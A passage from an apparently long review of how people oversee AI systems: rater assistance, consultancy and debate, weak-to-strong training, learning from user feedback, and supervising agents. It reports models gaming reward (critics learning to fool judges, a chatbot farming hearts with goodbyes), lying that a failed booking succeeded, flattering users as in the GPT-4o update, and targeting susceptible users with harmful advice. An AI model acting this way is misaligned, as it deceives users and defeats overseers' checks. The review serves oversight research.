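The researchers then tested ten forms of assistance on separate groups of raters. Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing them only search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Raters judged only 280 of the sentences, so their accuracy on those apparently rose from 71% to roughly 85%.

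As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best division of work keeps changing. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters should test it again once those raters have experience.

In Xu and colleagues' study, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy on the difficult questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, so most of the improvement could have come from copying it. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

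Critiques of code seem to face the same problem. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for finding bugs, outperformed individual people. People working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Critiques may also make raters think alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper based on the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This sample is far too small to establish the effect, but a developer could mistake this kind of agreement for accuracy.

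People accept machine suggestions too readily, both in rating and elsewhere, a tendency called automation bias. Jain and colleagues cite studies in which explanations for both possible answers reduced blind acceptance of the AI but also made people reject it more often when it was right. In other work, asking raters for a verdict before they saw the AI's advice reduced over-reliance.

### Questioning one model

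A rater can question the model instead of receiving fixed help. In the usual experiment, called consultancy, a model defends an assigned answer, and a judge questions it for several rounds before deciding. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the model scores 50%.

Carro and colleagues found no benefit from consultancy in their 2026 study of unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Judges were right 51.3% of the time before consultation and 48.8% after. A persuasive model can answer every question and still leave out the fact that would refute its argument, and the judge may not know enough to ask about it.

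Real models are usually right more than half the time, so deferring to them is more tempting. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple forms of oversight and found no overall advantage for either. In their main experiment, people searched online to check an AI system's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This happened with or without the extra help, perhaps because people who search for support for an answer often find some.

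In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both answers, which improved accuracy on items where the model was wrong, but not overall. They also reanalysed data from more encouraging earlier work and concluded that the human evaluators had probably known things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve. They say their own negative results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

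### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supply objections that a judge would miss. Two equally capable models receive opposite answers to defend. They argue for their answers and respond to each other over several rounds, and the judge picks a winner, which receives the reward during training. Debate depends on the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best way to win.

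Many experiments give the debaters a text that the judge cannot read. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and others, human debaters argued about a hidden story and showed the judge short quotations from it. Human judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy. When Akbir Khan and others used AI debaters in 2024, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael stresses that judges in Khan's study also became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning.

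That is an encouraging trend, because training will make debaters more persuasive. But these debates partly test whether an opponent can reveal a passage the judge has not seen. A rater who can see a whole program but cannot follow it has a different problem. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kenton and others in which debate without hidden text did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. They also cite a 2022 study in which short debates did not help people answer reading comprehension questions.

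In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with strong mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 or climate change. Participants judged factual claims with help from either two AI advisers arguing opposite sides or a single adviser. Debate improved accuracy by up to 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics.

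In Carro and colleagues' debates, which had no hidden text, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about subjects such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Other people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

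The debate group's accuracy rose by 16 points while the consultancy group's did not improve, but the debate group started about 10 points lower and finished only about 9 points higher. With roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, chance could explain the difference in final accuracy. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time still makes many mistakes.

AI judges gained less reliably from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Good results with one judge are therefore weak evidence about another. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate worked best against a stronger model, but in every game the overseer succeeded less often as the opposing model grew stronger.

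### How the wrong side can win

An AI debater can win votes through style alone. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style: repeating an early claim to anchor the judge, adding length, using jargon or arguing with logical fallacies.

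These styles moved verdicts towards the manipulating side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching the manipulation from one side to the other therefore changed the verdict for about 17 people in 100. The study was too small to show that any one of the four styles worked on its own. It also included only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average does not apply to debates in general.

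Only 30% of the participants who saw a manipulated debate could say which side had used the style. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who couldn't. People who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Asking judges to list the physical evidence before they vote might help, though the difference may arise only because careful readers are more likely to mention it.

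Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder to judge. Showing each story in both orders would separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories.

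A dishonest debater can also exploit ambiguity. Suppose a debater says that a medicine is "safe". If the opponent mentions a dangerous side effect, the debater can claim to have meant "safe at the usual dose". If the opponent disputes that too, the debater can switch to "safer than the alternatives". Cross-examination prevents this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, before it knew which objection was coming. The copy has to choose a meaning, and the judge can compare that meaning with the one the debater gives later.

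Cross-examination grew out of experiments with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that their improved rules fixed several problems but left a more serious one, for which they had no solution. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say which step fails. Judges cannot simply reject every such argument, because a long, correct argument can look the same.

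*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a mathematical answer. Suppose a debater, the prover, supports a conclusion with 100 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can work out which. Under the older rules, the opponent must name the false claim and has a one in a hundred chance of guessing it. Under the new rules, the opponent is an estimator who gives each claim a probability of being true, in this case 99%. These estimates imply that about one claim is false, so the judge has reason to doubt a conclusion that needs all 100. To beat the estimator, the prover must show that a particular estimate is wrong, which requires knowing where the error is.

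The proof assumes, among other things, that a true answer has an argument that holds up despite small errors in the estimates. No experiment with human judges seems to have tested this method. Cross-examination has had some use with people, but neither Carro and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues included it in their debates. People would also have to make sense of a hundred probabilities, which the proof assumes they can do.

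Training with debate has had some success with AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adding a critic kept the weaker judge reliable throughout training and made the policy more accurate. The researchers had to restrict what the players could do, because otherwise the critic learned to fool the judge. A critic rewarded for persuading people would also have an incentive to fool them.

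### Learning the right answer from weak judgements

Some researchers think that raters may not need to judge difficult work well. A strong model may already be able to do much of what the task requires and only need to learn which of its abilities people want it to use. It might then learn the intended rule from flawed labels without copying their errors. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation, in 2023. They used a weak model in place of people to label examples, then trained a stronger model on those labels.

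They measured the result as a share of the possible gain:

gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If a weak model is right 60% of the time, and a strong model is right 90% of the time when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, then training on the weak labels has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of GPT-2's size came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, using a training method that gave weight to its own confident answers. It gained much less when trained to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the task that matters most for RLHF.

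*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses weak-to-strong generalization mathematically as drawing out knowledge the strong model already has. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites work that extends the method to images and reasoning, and studies of what happens when the labels follow a misleading pattern or the test data differ from the training data.

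Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment gives the optimists some support. Their general reward model was trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers, not on the correct answers to these questions. Training another model against it still raised accuracy by 23 points once both models could read the story.

The case against this approach is strongest when raters share a mistake, because a strong model can learn the mistake too, as the larger networks learned ImageNet's wrong labels. A weak model's mistakes may also be a poor substitute for people's, because people's mistakes can follow a pattern that is easy to learn, such as favouring a confident tone.

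Reinforcement learning adds a further danger because a model trained to increase a judge's approval keeps generating new answers, which can lead the judge into mistakes it had never made before. This happened with the Gemini policy and its weaker judge. Training on a fixed set of weak labels exposes a model only to the mistakes in that set, so good results from it do not show that reinforcement learning against a judge is safe.

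A developer can test whether a model trained on ordinary raters' judgements learns to answer correctly or to repeat the raters' mistakes. The test uses questions that ordinary raters usually get wrong but specialists can settle with enough time. The developer holds these questions out of training, trains the model on the raters' judgements of similar questions, and then compares its answers to the held-out questions with those of both groups. If the model's answers match the raters' where the two groups differ, it has learned their mistakes, and the raters need help before they judge more work of that kind.

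## Learning from users after release

Paid raters judge an answer by reading it, but the person who asked the question often finds out later whether it worked, for example by running the code, baking the bread or arriving at the hotel. Developers would like to train on that knowledge, but most of what they can record is the user's reaction in the first few seconds.

### What users' reactions record

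| Signal | What it records | Who gives it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Pleasure or annoyance at one answer | The few people who bother to press a button | Flattery earns approval, and a justified refusal earns a complaint |
| Choice between two answers | Which one the user prefers on first reading | Users to whom the developer shows two answers | People in a hurry may pick either one just to continue |
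| Edit | What the user had to change | People working on text or code | The user may have changed their mind, or may edit in a program the developer cannot see |
| Retry or rephrased question | That the first answer fell short | Anyone | Some people retry for variety, or to get round a refusal |
| Returning another day | That the product is useful or has become a habit | Everyone, without any effort | Dependence looks the same as usefulness |
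| Leaving | That the conversation ended | Everyone, without any effort | Satisfied users leave, and so do users who have given up |

Explicit ratings come from a small and unusual share of conversations. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages, often in conversations about companionship, recommendations or personal writing. Suppose 5% of messages are in conversations about companionship and receive hearts 1% of the time, while the other 95% are practical and receive them 0.05% of the time. The overall rate is then about 0.1%, but about half of the hearts come from conversations about companionship.

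Users also tend to react before they see the consequences. If a travel assistant fails to book a flight but reports success, the user may give a thumbs-up immediately and find out only at the airport that they have no booking. By then, the thumbs-up may already be in the training data.

People can also want something in the moment that they would rather not want. Someone who asks a chatbot to confirm that a quarrel was entirely their partner's fault may enjoy the confirmation but wish they were more willing to hear the other side. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls such wishes about one's own preferences meta-preferences. If the user gives the chatbot's reply a thumbs-up, the rating records their enjoyment but not their meta-preference.

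### What users notice that raters miss

The first argument for user feedback is that users see far more answers than a team can check. If a fault affects one answer in 100,000, a team that checks 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of missing it, while 100 million answers to users will contain about a thousand examples. Users also bring languages, jobs and problems that nobody thought to include in the raters' prompts. Han and colleagues add that raters follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from users'.

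Some users investigate faults on their own. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. One person pitched deliberately weak business ideas to the chatbot, and it praised them all. Others put the same question to several chatbots, or asked it in different ways to see whether the answer changed.

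Developers cannot treat all agreement as a fault, because some people on the same forum who were dealing with trauma or isolation wanted affirmation and said it helped them. People who post about flattery are not typical users, so the study cannot show how many users share either view. Still, raters working from one rubric might have missed both.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues tested user feedback as a reward on real users. They chose hearts as the feedback signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of answers a person hearted was associated with 8% higher odds of being active then. This does not show that hearts measure lasting benefit, because people who already like a chatbot will both press hearts and come back.

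The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Its average predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rates of ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They then trained three versions of a policy with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They compared the three in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random, using at least a million prompts for each.

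| Weight on hearts | Heart rate | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and began to end conversations early. People often react to a farewell with a heart, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised correct refusals.

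A 28% gain means 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. If hearts caused people to stay, at the rate the researchers measured, this gain would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The 9.7% gain has a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can give many hearts.

Han and colleagues say that training on hearts maintained helpfulness, but this is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. The score came from a reward model trained on paid raters' choices, so some of the fall may reflect a real difference between the raters' tastes and the users'. But few users are likely to have wanted the repeated goodbyes.

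### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On Thursday 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. It completed the release on Friday, and by Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

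OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. The update had passed most of its checks. The model generally did well on automatic tests of its abilities and behaviour. In a small A/B test, which tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. It had to weigh the favourable test results against a few people's impressions, and it decided to release the update.

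These events are well established, since OpenAI was describing its own decisions and had little reason to invent unflattering ones. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

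A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed. The incident is therefore good evidence that a bad update can receive favourable user ratings, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused the problem.

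OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to let volunteers try some updates first. It also said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the incident, and the two accounts contain no results from them.

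The kind of user feedback that may have pushed the model towards flattery also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI recognised the fault while monitoring users' reactions over the weekend, and those reactions contributed to the model's withdrawal.

### What agreeable answers do to the people who read them

GPT-4o flattered users so heavily that people complained. Milder agreement from a model may affect users' judgement while they approve of it. The best evidence for this comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, whose final version Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026.

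On average, 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight turns.

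| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

People who had the live chats rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Whether the replies were warm or neutral in style made no clear difference to how much they changed people's judgements. Telling participants that a person had written the replies also made no clear difference to this, although participants trusted the advice more when told it came from a person.

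Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so part of the effect may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. They had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Nobody can check who was right in the real conflicts, so greater confidence was not necessarily a mistake. The study mainly measured participants' intentions straight after one conversation. It does not show whether they later apologised, or whether months of such advice would make them more stubborn.

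Advice can also change decisions without affecting ratings. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three drug company stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to a person's circumstances and values, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Ratings of the AI's quality, correctness and trustworthiness did not detectably differ between the two versions, so a developer who compared them by ratings alone would probably have called them equivalent. Because no ranking was objectively right, the experiment shows that the AI influenced people but not that it harmed them.

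### Different answers for susceptible users

A model that knows something about its users can learn to treat them differently. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 people who are tempted to take drugs, and 20 of them would welcome encouragement to take them. Careful advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of the other 980 but only 30% of the 20. Encouragement gets one from 10% of the 980 and 90% of the 20.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-ups from the 980 | From the 20 | Total |
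|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone carefully | 784 | 6 | 790 |
| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only the 20 | 784 | 18 | 802 |

The third policy earns the most approval, so training favours it if the conversations contain clues to who the 20 are. A developer watching the total would see a 1.5% improvement.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this result in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety. Other language models played its users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations with KTO, the method that learns from single good or bad marks.

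In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted it to. It did this even when only 2% of users rewarded such answers, and it kept giving the others appropriate advice. When the researchers asked it to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and users could not see the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether the weather suited their trip.

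Adding safety examples worked no better, reducing the harmful behaviour only a little even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Yet the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity improved. When only 2% of users were susceptible, those tests showed no difference between the trained model and the original, presumably because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful answers.

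Williams and colleagues used simulated users, partly because testing real users could have harmed them. They chose which simulated users would reward bad advice and described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although they report that the effect persisted without such explicit descriptions. The simulation shows that a model can learn during training to identify a small group whose approval is easy to win, but not how many real people belong to such a group or how easily a model could recognise them from their messages.

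A model has less opportunity to learn what will work on a particular person when raters judge other people's conversations than when users rate their own. It usually knows nothing about the rater, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general.

### Feedback loops

So far, users' reactions have changed the model. The model can also change its users, which closes the loop.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the groups were more sad than happy, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

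Fifty new people did the task with the network. They gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Their initial answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they were not copying it. When people worked with other people's answers instead, they developed no bias.

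The network exaggerated the bias because the human labels were inconsistent. If labels are random except that 53% are "more sad", the best way to predict them is to answer "more sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on such labels, it did that. When they used accurate labels with the same small bias, the network's bias stayed at 3%. Random errors can therefore enlarge a bias when a network learns from them, even though they seem harmless when a developer averages ratings.

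The effect also depended on what participants believed about their partner, and those who thought the network was another person ended at 55.3% instead of 61.4%. In another task, people estimated what share of dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, so a loop can also make people's judgement more accurate.

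Stable Diffusion, a real image generator, had a similar effect. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. One hundred people chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, before and after seeing such pictures. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns barely changed.

These results come from a laboratory and cover only one cycle of the feedback loop. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the newly biased answers, so the experiment does not show whether the bias would keep growing or level off. They also did not test how long the bias lasts.

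A system's predictions can come true because people adapt to them. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) let people take either a closed box alone or the box plus a sure dollar. They told participants that an AI had put $3 in the box only if it predicted that they would take the box alone. In a version with 201 people and five rounds, the supposed AI repeated the same prediction for each person in every round, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The increase came from the people it always predicted would take both. Their box was always empty, so more of them learned to take the dollar as well.

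Recommendation systems could produce the same effect. If a music service predicts that a listener wants only sad songs and offers little else, the listener will play sad songs and the prediction will look accurate. The listener may also come to like sad songs more. Play counts cannot show whether the listener already had this taste or the service created it. Franklin and colleagues warn that such loops can change what people want, and propose asking users which changes they would welcome and which methods of influence they accept. They argue the point without presenting new data. A service could test for the effect by recommending a style of music to a random half of its listeners, then asking both halves how much they like it.

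Text generated by models also returns as training data when people publish it on the web. The main worry is a loss of variety. If one document in 100 mentions an unusual baking method, a sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of omitting it, and a model trained only on that sample cannot pass the method on. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before, and found that unusual content disappeared first. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in the same year that adding generated text to the original human text, instead of replacing it, avoided the decline. Developers normally keep their older human data, so the second experiment is closer to what they do.

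### Using approval with care

A developer can ask users to rate an answer again once they know how things turned out. For a booking, the right time is after the trip, and for advice about a quarrel it might be two weeks later. Comparing the two ratings shows which kinds of answer people regret approving. Since few people reply, the developer should choose users at random, pay them a little for replies, and check whether those who reply resemble those who do not.

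Return visits are a poor substitute for that second opinion. They are a long-term measure, but people who used the sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to use it again. A developer who replaced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with return visits could therefore reward the same flattery.

Measuring slow effects requires a holdout group, a random sample of users who stay on the old version for months while the others get the new one. An A/B test lasting a few days would miss a bias that takes weeks to develop. Suppose 5% of users on the old version later regret following its advice, and 6% on the new one. The developer would need answers from about 8,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer must assign people to the groups, not individual messages, because the effect builds up within a person. Keeping people on the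 old version would be wrong if it has a serious fault. A holdout group also can't measure changes that reach everyone, such as generated text on the web.

The way a developer weights feedback determines whose approval counts most. If ten enthusiasts give 50 hearts each and 400 other people give one each, the enthusiasts supply 56% of the hearts but make up only 2% of the people. Giving each person one vote corrects this, and weighting by type of use keeps ratings of companionable chat from shaping how the model answers tax questions. But weighting does not protect a small susceptible group, because harm to its members barely affects the average. To look for such harm, a developer can send the model the same question from users who differ only in how lonely, trusting or dependent they seem, and have people compare the answers.

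Raw approval should also have a limited role in training. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding an answer for heart reactions only when it also scores well for helpfulness. When a log records the outcome, as with a booking, the reward should depend on that outcome, regardless of what the user thought at the time. Thumbs-down ratings are useful outside training too, because reviewers can read the rated conversations and look for faults that nobody had thought to test for. Complaints and deliberate manipulation can look alike in the data, which is another reason to have someone read a sample before training on it.

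Before an A/B test begins, the developer should also decide which concerns from expert testers would delay a release. A tester's sense that something is off is easy to overrule once the test results look good, as OpenAI's did.

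## Supervising AI systems in use

Many AI systems work under a person who can accept, correct or stop what they do, because testing before release does not catch every fault. A supervisor's mistake can do harm at once, without first passing through training as a rater's mistake must. For example, a programmer might let an AI agent delete the wrong database.

### Advice, approval and monitoring

A radiologist who sees a suggested diagnosis beside a scan receives advice but still makes the decision. A programmer whose agent asks before running each command approves or refuses actions the agent has chosen. An operator who monitors an agent watches for trouble while it works, and the agent continues unless the operator steps in.

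| | What the person must notice | What they must know | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | That the suggestion does not fit this case | The subject, and which facts the system lacked | Decide without the system, and overrule it without being punished |
| Approval | That one request among many routine ones is dangerous | What the action would change, and whether anyone could undo it | Take the time to read, refuse, or ask for a safer way |
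| Monitoring | That the work is going wrong, with no prompt to look | What normal work looks like, and how fast harm could follow | Stop the system in time and leave things in a safe state |

People may supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often when something looked unusual. They had largely moved from approving steps to monitoring the agent, which spares them routine questions but requires them to notice problems without being prompted.

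### Trusting a system too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on the two kinds of mistake it causes: people follow wrong advice (errors of commission), and they miss problems that the system did not flag (errors of omission). Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, as described in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explained the bias by how people divide their attention. Someone with a dozen things to watch will give the least attention to the one that a machine usually gets right, which is sensible except when the machine is wrong.

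The effect can be large even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. Hospitals would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong on 30% of scans, so the experiment shows how much wrong suggestions can influence radiologists, but not how often they do so in practice.

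People who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound ones.

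The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. An interface that lets people approve with one click but requires a typed reason to refuse therefore encourages approval.

People also reject good advice. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause this, as when a household takes the battery out of a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it did better than a person. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical may therefore only lead them to reject good suggestions instead of accepting bad ones. They need a way to tell which suggestions are good.

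Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which the researchers, given only the physicians' notes, could do little better than guess which consultations had used the chatbot. This is evidence against physicians copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but it does not show that they would have caught a serious error. The notes would also look the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot.

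### Long watches and rare dangers

An older finding from psychology is relevant to anyone who approves or monitors an AI system all day. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline over time the vigilance decrement.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This prevalence effect occurs even in short sessions. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed the effect in 2005 with a simplified version of baggage screening, in which people searched for tools hidden among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

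The two effects can combine when people supervise an AI agent, because they see a great deal of material and nearly all of it is harmless. A safer agent makes fewer errors, which may make each one harder for a person to catch.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Signal detection theory gives a way to measure these problems. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That gives 8 catches and about 50 false alarms (5% of 990), so only 14% of the flags are correct.

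The reviewer can still be useful. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, checking all 58 takes less than ten hours and prevents eight harmful actions. But six in seven flags are groundless, so whoever receives them may stop taking them seriously.

If the catch rate falls to 60%, the number of harmful actions that get through doubles, from 2 to 4. How the flags change depends on why the catch rate fell.

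| Reviewer | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert: catches 80%, flags 5% of harmless actions | 8 | 2 | about 50 | 14% |
| Inattentive: catches 60%, flags 5% | 6 | 4 | about 50 | 11% |
| Reluctant: catches 60%, flags 1.3% | 6 | 4 | about 13 | 32% |

The theory separates a person's ability to tell harmful from harmless actions, called sensitivity, from how much suspicion they need before they flag one, called the criterion. Sensitivity is:

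d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. The alert reviewer has a d′ of about 2.5. The inattentive reviewer's d′ is 1.9, so this person has become worse at telling the two kinds of action apart. The reluctant reviewer's d′ is still 2.5, so this person can tell them apart as well as before. But this reviewer has come to expect that everything is fine and wants stronger evidence before objecting. Wolfe's group later attributed most of the prevalence effect to this kind of shift in how much evidence people require.

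A manager who judges reviewers by how often their flags are right will rank the reviewer who is reluctant to flag actions above the alert one, even though the reluctant reviewer lets through twice as many harmful actions. Measuring what a reviewer misses requires knowing which actions were harmful.

### Do people and AI do better together?

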